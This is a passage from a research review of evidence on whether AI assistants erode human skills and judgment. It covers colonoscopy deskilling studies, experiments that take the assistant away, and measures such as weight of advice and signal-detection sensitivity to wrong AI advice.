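Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the second period, so the centers could take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI but not the first 100 at each center. Osmani points out that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired.

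Patients from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Those in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. However, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. But they did not know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come in, so they could not adjust for those patients' reasons.

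The results with AI give another reason to suspect that the patients differed. On days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% from before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomized trials may exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups have also become used to AI and do worse without it. But detection fell both with the software and without it, as it would have if the winter patients simply had fewer adenomas.

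Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes in the critical appraisal *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Recording it would have helped to show whether the doctors were hurrying. She also finds it unclear whether all the later patients without AI were part of the randomization.

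Detection rates fell most at the centers where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, accept the drop but interpret it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practice spotting growths less and pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study has no data on whether the doctors did anything else better.

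In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that further trials must establish whether the effect is real. Press coverage has been less careful. In June 2026, Scientific American wrote that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

### Follow-up studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection rates at a Japanese hospital that had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. They analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, half of them done without the software. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start kept their higher detection rates when they worked without AI, and weaker ones showed no significant change.

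The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) points out that the study took place at a single center, none of the doctors were beginners, and the team included developers of the software. The patients may not have been comparable either, since doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the colonoscopies without AI and 16 in the same number with it. Okumura and colleagues, in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), attribute this to unmeasured differences between patients. General improvement over three years could also have hidden some loss of skill.

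The most informative follow-up is a Norwegian trial, because it tested doctors after they had stopped using the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. This measure needs no laboratory analysis but depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

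| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI use |
| Norway, experienced (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected AI to improve detection and the improvement to last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but the gain that appeared to remain afterwards is misleading. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They tended to have low detection rates, so the group's average rose when they did a smaller share of the procedures. In an analysis that accounted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after AI as before (odds ratio 1.03, plausible range 0.79 to 1.34).

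For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with a range from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting drop as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, since the Polish ratio was 0.69. A smaller drop is still possible, because at the bottom of the range detection would have fallen from 28% to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary. During the measurement period, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the drop was temporary, both results could be right, but nobody has reported how the Polish doctors did after a longer break. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, which would have given them little chance to become dependent on it.

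The Norwegian trial had no group that never used AI, so it can't rule out that the less experienced doctors would have improved more without it over the 17 months, on average, between their first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues do cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, which would leave less room for such improvement. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, identifies unaided performance after training with AI as the priority for future research.

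The colonoscopy studies provide weak evidence of a short-term drop on days without AI and no good evidence of a lasting loss of skill. They also concern visual search, a small part of what people ask AI assistants to do.

### Measures worth borrowing

The most useful idea from the cockpit experiments is the seeded failure, an error that researchers plant in an aid's output to see whether the user catches it. Real errors are rare in a good assistant, and researchers may not know about them. With a planted error, they know what was wrong and when the user saw it. They can plant omissions as well as bad recommendations, and give the same material to people without the assistant to find out who could have noticed the problem at all. They also need to count false alarms, because a user who objects to everything will catch every error.

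Planted errors have to be infrequent. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people stay alert when a system's reliability visibly varies, so an assistant that suddenly starts making many mistakes may reduce the complacency that researchers want to measure. Outside the laboratory, researchers also have to correct each planted error before anyone acts on it.

Checking behavior is worth recording alongside the failures because it shows whether a user who missed an error had looked for it. Records of what people opened or looked at are better than their recollections, which proved unreliable among pilots. A fall in checking over several months may only mean that users have learned where the assistant is reliable. The fall is more worrying if they also check less on the kinds of question the assistant often gets wrong.

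The third measure is how well people perform without AI at scheduled times. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track results with and without AI separately, and that doctors regularly practice with the AI off. An office could do the same by having people handle a few cases a month without the assistant. Some of these cases should follow a longer break from AI to avoid carryover effects. The office would also need a comparison group without AI, which a staggered rollout can provide until everyone has the assistant.

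Regular work without AI may also preserve the skill it is used to measure. A doctor who works unaided every Friday may keep a skill because of that practice, and the results would then reveal little about colleagues who never switch the software off. Researchers could address this by randomly varying how often people work unaided, which would also help show how much practice a skill needs. Employers could then decide which skills are worth the time. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Lei et al*, accept some loss of skill in exchange for useful tools, as with calculators and arithmetic, but would protect life-critical skills such as resuscitation.

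## How well do people perform when the AI assistant is taken away?

Much of the evidence on doctors comes from comparing the months before and after new software arrived, when other things changed too. Researchers studying assistants such as ChatGPT can often make a cleaner comparison by randomly choosing who gets the assistant and then taking it away. Most of these experiments last about an hour or less, though a few run for weeks. People who lost the assistant did worse than people who never had it in some experiments, and just as well or better in others.

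### How a removal test works

A complete removal test measures how well people perform without the assistant, lets them use it for a while, then takes it away and tests them again. It also includes a comparison group that never had the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete test with 124 American adults, who solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five clues.

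Everyone first solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, one group continued alone, while two other groups could press a button to have a simulated AI reveal the right place for one object. The researchers deducted points for each press, with a smaller deduction for one group than the other. Then they took the button away, and everyone solved more puzzles alone.

Wu and colleagues scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. From the first phase to the last, this score rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. People without help improved about 50% more than those with cheap help, so the AI may have reduced how much its users gained from practice. The evidence for this is weak, since a gap of that size could easily be chance in groups of about 40. Without the no-help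 group for comparison, a researcher might have credited the AI for the improvement in the cheap-help group.

The researchers also needed the baseline to distinguish people who had become worse from people who had improved less. Scores from the assisted phase could not replace the final test either. When Wu and colleagues used those scores to predict how people would do alone, the predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who had not.

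### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three removal tests with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three problems alone. The comparison group did all 15 alone. People in both groups could skip problems, and they saw the solution to any problem they got wrong.

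The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, while the comparison group solved 74% (*d* = −0.45). The AI group also skipped more of them (20% vs. 11%).

The measured gap is probably too large because of how the researchers excluded people. To leave out those who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass this filter by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, which therefore kept more of its weakest members. If everyone excluded would have solved none of the last three problems, including them would bring both groups' averages to about 55% and eliminate the gap. That assumption is extreme, but the result depends enough on who was excluded that the first experiment is weak evidence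 by itself.

Liu and colleagues recognized the flaw and fixed it in their second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone did three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. This time they dropped about 12% of each group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with the solutions to the easy problems and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case losing a sidebar was itself distracting.

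The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group solved 77% (*d* = −0.20), so the effect was less than half as large as before. The AI group skipped 10% and the comparison group skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. This experiment, the largest of the three, therefore does not confirm that people give up more often after using AI.

Two details make even the six-point gap hard to interpret. The researchers counted a skipped problem as wrong, so the score combines ability with willingness to try. Of the problems people attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the comparison group about 83%. Also, one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem. People in the comparison group had already worked on it by hand, while many in the AI group had only copied the answer, so some of the gap may come from the comparison group remembering that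 problem.

The third experiment tested 168 people, after exclusions, on reading questions. Each question presented two short texts on a disputed matter, such as whether esports are sports, and asked how one writer would respond to the other. The AI group had GPT-5 for five questions and then answered three alone. On those three, it got 76% right, compared with 89% for the comparison group (*d* = −0.42). It also skipped more questions (8% against 1%), counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. This task is closer to judgment than fractions are, because readers have to weigh one argument against another. But this was also the smallest experiment, and the plausible range for *d* is −0.73 to −0.11.

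### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. The 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%.

These figures suggest that asking for answers does harm but asking for hints doesn't, though stronger people may have been more likely to choose hints. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but such problems can't distinguish fairly good people from very good ones.

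The people who ignored the AI outscored the comparison group by 12 points, even though both groups worked through the problems alone. Using AI can't explain that gap, and chance is unlikely to. More capable or more motivated people probably chose to do without the AI. The same kind of self-selection may explain much of the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

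Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Borrowed or kept?* by randomly assigning participants to three groups. Each participant wrote an essay on either banning private cars from city centers or adopting a four-day work week. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI panel opened, then compare their points with the AI's and write the final text themselves. A second group had the AI write the essay and changed as little as possible, and a third had no AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote about the other topic without AI. Two raters who didn't know the group assignments scored the reasoning.

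People who had adopted the AI's text reasoned a little worse than those who had never had AI (*d* = −0.28), but people who had drafted first did not. The researchers analyzed 659 of the 900 people who started. Those left out included 69 people in the no-AI group who had apparently used AI anyway. The researchers found the same pattern when they estimated the missing scores and included everyone.

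So how people use an assistant can affect what they do next, even when they didn't choose to use it that way. The experiment doesn't show which part of the process matters, because those who drafted first also compared, revised and rewrote more. The researchers also deliberately made the copying more extreme than in ordinary use, where few people follow a rule to change as little as possible.

### Mathematics classes, a new programming library and a surprise test

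In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI assistants for mathematics practice with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group used GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

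During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. GPT Tutor's hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but a teacher judging by practice scores would have badly overestimated what the GPT Tutor students had learned.

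*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a milder version of this in a course where students learned to write proofs. Seventy-five randomly chosen students got an AI support system earlier than 78 others. Those with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, not a detectable difference.

Adults learning a new skill for work can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who were learning an unfamiliar programming library called Trio. Everyone did two coding tasks, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*d* = −0.74), with the largest gap on debugging (finding out why code fails). The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.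 With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about −0.2 to −1.3.

According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. As with the hints, the engineers chose how to use the AI.

Most of these researchers tested people soon after they had used the assistant, but Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and half used lecture notes, textbooks and ordinary search engines. He gave the 85 students who came back a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right, and the other group got 68.5% (*d* = −0.68).

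The ChatGPT group had also studied much less, 3.2 hours on average against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. An assistant may therefore harm learning partly by letting students stop early, which would be simpler to fix than a loss of ability.

The study has other limitations. Nobody checked whether the traditional group avoided AI, though if some of them used it, the true gap may be larger. Each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them, so many questions may have covered material the student had never studied closely. Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but he did not test anyone just after the presentations, and his forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with.

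### Experiments that found benefit or no harm

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. One group could use ChatGPT and other AI tools, while the rest could use only resources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a short test without help and returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay.

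In the July 2026 version of the paper, students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations, because scores were less spread out on the second test. The essays the AI group wrote alone in the second week were also clearer and more relevant to the question. Since 97% of students returned, dropouts are unlikely to explain the result.

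Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Proctors' notes and students' own reports suggest that students with AI access broke the rules more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to about a third of the gain. The result from a week later is therefore more convincing than the immediate one.

The researchers also used chat logs to separate students who had the AI do the work from students who worked with it. The first group wrote much better essays than the comparison group while they had the AI, but not a week later. The second group kept more of its gain on the knowledge test. With so few students in each group, though, the difference between them is uncertain, and the students had again chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

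Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss and a report with a chart and a table, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which greatly improved their replies. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without the assistant.

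Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who had not. Among people with more education, assistant users scored 0.07 standard deviations higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who asked the AI for help with most of the task, the people who spent longer on it scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the later questions than those who finished quickly.

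However, the questions were about the case people had just worked on. Someone whose assistant had identified the cause of the problem could repeat that diagnosis without being any better at diagnosing a new one, so Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the gain "learning". Their experiment shows that people took in some of what the AI told them, but it couldn't have detected a decline in their ability to solve problems.

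Several smaller studies also found no harm. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people on algebra and statistics. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT learned more than those who received no help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but did not change their skill afterwards. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports gains in a game with AI but no reliable difference in the rounds without it.

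### What could explain the split

The table shows the main results. Negative effects mean that people who had used AI did worse than those who had not.

| Experiment | Design | Delay before unaided test | Unaided outcome | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first | GPT-5 with ready answers, or no AI | None | Fractions | −0.45, probably inflated by exclusions |
| Liu and colleagues, second | Same, with fairer exclusions | None | Fractions | −0.20 |
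| Liu and colleagues, third | GPT-5, or no AI | None | Reading questions | −0.42 |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | Adopt AI's essay, draft first, or no AI | 15–20 minutes | New essay | −0.28 if adopted; not below no-AI group if drafted first |
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain GPT-4, tutor with hints, or textbook | After practice | Mathematics exam | −0.19 plain; no detectable harm with tutor |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Early or later access to AI in a course | Next midterm | Exam | No detectable difference |
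| Shen and Tamkin | AI assistant, or no AI | None | Quiz on new library | −0.74 |
| Barcaui | ChatGPT, or traditional study | 45 days | Knowledge test | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Any AI tool, or no AI | None, then a week | Knowledge tests | +0.27, then +0.27 |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1, or no AI | None | Questions on the same case | +0.17 less educated; +0.07 more educated (may be chance) |

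Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since several of the experiments are small. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments and found an average effect of +0.18, so the table alone should not be taken to show that AI generally harms unaided performance. However, some of the assistants in those 13 experiments were tutors built for teaching.

The results differ partly because the assistants gave different kinds of help. Harm appeared mostly where the assistant could provide finished answers, code or essays, and was smaller or absent where the assistant gave hints or people had to think first. The best evidence comes from Bastani and colleagues and from Liu, Guo and colleagues, who assigned these conditions at random. But Contractor and Reyes gave students an ordinary chatbot that could write their essays, and those students learned more.

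A better explanation may be whether the assistant did the work that people were later tested on. In the fraction experiments, the AI did calculations that people later had to do themselves, and in Argentina it supplied the diagnosis that they later had to give. At Middlebury, it explained the facts and concepts that were on the test. An assistant can convey information well while depriving its users of practice in a skill. This would also explain why having the AI write the essay at Middlebury hurt scores on a knowledge test less than one might expect. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because nobody has tested the same people on both knowledge and skill.

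The comparison group's practice matters just as much. In the fraction experiments, people without AI worked through a dozen similar problems and saw the solution whenever they failed, which prepared them well for the three that followed. A printed answer key might have done as much harm as GPT-5, but Liu and colleagues did not test that. At Middlebury, students without AI spent more than half their time on writing activities, while those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, which was probably better preparation for a multiple-choice test.

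The experiments also differed in total study time. Both groups at Middlebury used almost all of their 35 minutes, whereas the ChatGPT users in Barcaui's experiment stopped studying much sooner than the other participants. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result holds study time roughly constant and that students outside the laboratory may use AI to finish early. Both results could be right if AI makes an hour of study more productive but leads people to study for fewer hours.

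The results show no clear pattern by length of delay before the test. Studies found both harm and benefit immediately after removal, a benefit after a week, and harm after 45 days. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments, one that tested people after 24 hours and one after a week, and both found a benefit of 0.41. These results would be surprising if the harm found immediately after removal were always permanent, but the tasks differ too much to draw a firm conclusion.

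Payment for correct answers may matter too. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right. Participants at Middlebury earned a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and those in Argentina could earn a larger gift card for better answers. Someone who has just lost a tool that gave instant answers has little reason to work through a tedious fraction problem for no extra pay. Paying a dollar for each correct answer might reduce the harm, and this would be easy to test.

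### Why an immediate test can't identify the cause

A gap in scores between groups just after the assistant is removed could come from erosion, forgone learning or a carryover effect. Suppose two groups each score 60 on a baseline test. One group then practices alone, while the other uses an assistant. On an immediate unaided test, the first group scores 70 and the second scores 60.

Three explanations would produce the same immediate scores. The most obvious is that the assistant's users missed 10 points of learning. They may instead have learned as much as the others but tried less hard because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, in which case they would score 70 too after a few days. Or their ability may have fallen to 55, but they scored 5 points higher because the assistant had done the hard work and they were fresh. A later test would then find that they had lost 5 points of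 ability besides missing 10 points of learning.

A baseline that suits the task can rule out some explanations. None of the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study knew Trio beforehand, so the gap can't reflect erosion of their knowledge of it. It must reflect forgone learning, a carryover effect or both. The fraction experiments are less clear because the participants already had some skill. In the second experiment, people who had asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, while the comparison group scored one point higher.

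Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, although this result looks like erosion. The final problems were mostly harder than the first ones, so people who had copied answers may have missed the practice they needed. They may also have stopped trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes ordinary effort seem slower and harder. This impression is a carryover effect if it fades overnight, but if people form it again every day, it could become a lasting unwillingness to think things through, even though their ability is intact.

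Testing the same people again several days later would help rule out a carryover effect. Contractor and Reyes did this and found that most of the benefit remained. None of the researchers in the table who found harm immediately after removal reports a later test of the same people, and Barcaui reports only a later test. Even a gap that lasted for weeks after one session would more likely be forgone learning than erosion, because a single session takes away very little of the practice that maintains an established skill.

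## How can independent judgment be tested?

A removal test usually measures how many questions people answer correctly without the assistant. It provides little information about their checking, their confidence or their willingness to withhold an answer, but researchers have other tests for these. Most take a few minutes, so a study could repeat them every month. Many leave the assistant available and record what people do with its advice, so they measure reliance directly but judgment only indirectly.

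### Weight of advice

When advice comes as a number, researchers can measure how far people move toward it. A person makes an estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a user guesses that repainting a house will take 100 hours. The assistant estimates 160, and the user settles on 145. The user has moved 45 of the 60 hours toward the assistant's estimate, so the weight is 45/60 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it completely.

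A weight of 0.75 is very high by the usual standards. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical average weight at 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave two AI advisers weights of 0.38 and 0.41, and a human expert 0.44.

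But a high weight may be correct. Suppose neither the user nor the assistant tends to guess too high or too low, their errors are unrelated, and the standard deviation of the errors is 20 hours for the user and 10 for the assistant. If the user gives the assistant's estimate a weight of *w*, the variance of the final error is 400(1 − *w*)² + 100*w*², which is smallest when *w* = 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this method to Bates and Granger in 1969, and *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) derives the same rule for people revising their opinions.

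At the best weight, the final error has a standard deviation of 8.9 hours. At 0.75 it is 9.0 hours, so the user in the example has combined the two estimates almost perfectly. At the typical weight of 0.3 it is 14.3 hours, which is worse than the 10 hours the user would get by copying the assistant. Sticking to one's own opinion therefore does not necessarily show good judgment. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people missed accuracy gains averaging 13% because they trusted themselves too much, even when the researchers told them how they compared with the adviser.

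The best weight also depends on whether the errors are unrelated. If they had a correlation of 0.5 in this example, the best weight would be 1, because the user's guess would add nothing to the assistant's. A user who has learned most of what they know about a subject from the assistant may be close to this case.

A rise in the weight over several months is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The best weight would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 if the assistant improved and the standard deviation of its errors fell from 10 to about 6.7, or if the user got worse and the standard deviation of the user's errors rose from 20 to 30. A user who responded sensibly would show the same increase in either case.

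Researchers can use the initial estimates to tell the two cases apart, because people make them before seeing any advice. If researchers know the true answers, they can track how accurate these estimates are from month to month. The advice experiment then also tests unaided judgment on a small scale, without extra tasks. People who know that help is coming may not try hard on the initial estimate, so researchers should reward its accuracy separately.

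The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. A user who starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 105 gets a weight of 2.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore dropped cases where the gap was under five units and cut off the remaining weights at 0 and 1.

Averages can also hide how people use advice. A mean of 0.3 could describe someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or someone who fully adopts three pieces of advice in ten and ignores the rest. Whether the second person has good judgment depends on whether those three were the good ones.

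### Accepting correct and wrong advice

Researchers can test whether people are selective in the right way by giving them a mixture of correct and deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they accept each. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, turns the two acceptance rates into two separate measures. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory this way.

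Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well someone tells correct advice from wrong advice. The criterion, *c*, is their general inclination to accept or reject advice of either kind. If *H* is the share of correct advice they accept and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a *d′* of 0. A negative *c* means a leaning toward acceptance, and a positive *c* a leaning toward rejection.

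A user might at first accept 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, and after six months accept 95% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice.

| | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After six months | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 |

The drops in *d′* and *c* mean that the user has become worse at telling correct advice from wrong and more willing to accept any advice. Most of the increase in accepted errors comes from the change in *c*. The user would have accepted about 77% of the wrong advice if only *c* had changed and *d′* had stayed at 1.03, compared with about 64% if only *d′* had changed.

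The distinction matters because accepting more advice may be a good decision. The user now rejects 5 fewer of every 100 pieces of correct advice and accepts 20 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice. If these two errors are equally harmful, the change helps overall when the assistant is right more than 80% of the time. At 90%, the user handles 87.5% of the advice correctly, up from 85%, even though *d′* has fallen. A lower *d′* is a worse sign than a lower *c* because users don't benefit from being less able to recognize errors.

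In older studies, people often accepted too little of the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues analyzed ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. The formulas above give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done far better to copy it.

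Advice tests may also be a poor proxy for unaided ability. In the datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in *d′* or *c* between people who did the task well alone and those who did it badly. If that holds for AI assistants, a user's unaided ability could decline considerably without changing their score on an advice test.

Researchers also need to know what people thought before they saw the advice, since some would have made the same mistake without it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Many of the researchers then counted how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice.

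However, asking users to answer first may change the behavior under study. In the essay experiment described earlier, people who had to draft their own position before seeing the AI's position later reasoned no worse than people without AI. A monthly test that makes users commit to an answer might protect their judgment in a similar way, though a few minutes a month is probably too little to matter much.

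Collecting enough wrong advice is the harder problem. With 20 correct and 20 wrong pieces, one person's *d′* has a standard error of almost 0.5, twice the drop in the example. Planted errors have to be rare, and at one error in 20, collecting 20 of them takes 400 pieces of advice. Researchers will usually have to average *d′* over many users instead of diagnosing individuals.

### Cognitive surrender

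In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking about the task. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

The three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

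In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the assistant and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access solved 71.0% of the problems when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without it.

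The 79.8% overstates how often the assistant misled people. The assistant's wrong answers were ones people tend to give on their own, and Shaw and Nave did not record what participants thought before they asked. The drop in accuracy is a better guide. It was about 14 points across all problems, including those where people didn't consult the assistant. If the assistant had no effect on those, it turned about 27 of every 100 answers from right to wrong on the problems where people consulted it. That is still a large effect, given that participants were free to ignore the assistant.

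In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows the results of applying the signal detection formulas to the overall rates at which people followed the assistant.

| Group | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
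| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Payment and feedback together raised *d′* from 0.31 to 1.22 but changed *c* only a little, so people could recognize many more of the wrong answers than they usually did. A low *d′* is therefore weak evidence of lost ability, because it may only mean that people saw no reason to try. A study that repeats the test every month should offer the same reward each time, and should probably offer a higher reward to a random subset of users. If scores fall among users offered the usual reward but not among those offered the higher one, users have become less willing to check but are still able to.

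The other groups in the table received neither payment nor feedback, but their *d′* ranged from 0.19 to 0.62. Some came from a university laboratory and others from the internet. Differences between samples can be larger than any change we might expect over six months, so researchers need to follow the same people instead of comparing new samples at each date.

"Surrender" is also a claim about what happens in people's minds, which the experiments did not measure. In the first experiment, participants rejected wrong answers almost three times as often as correct ones, so at least some of them were thinking. Others may have worked through the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

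### Saying "I don't know"

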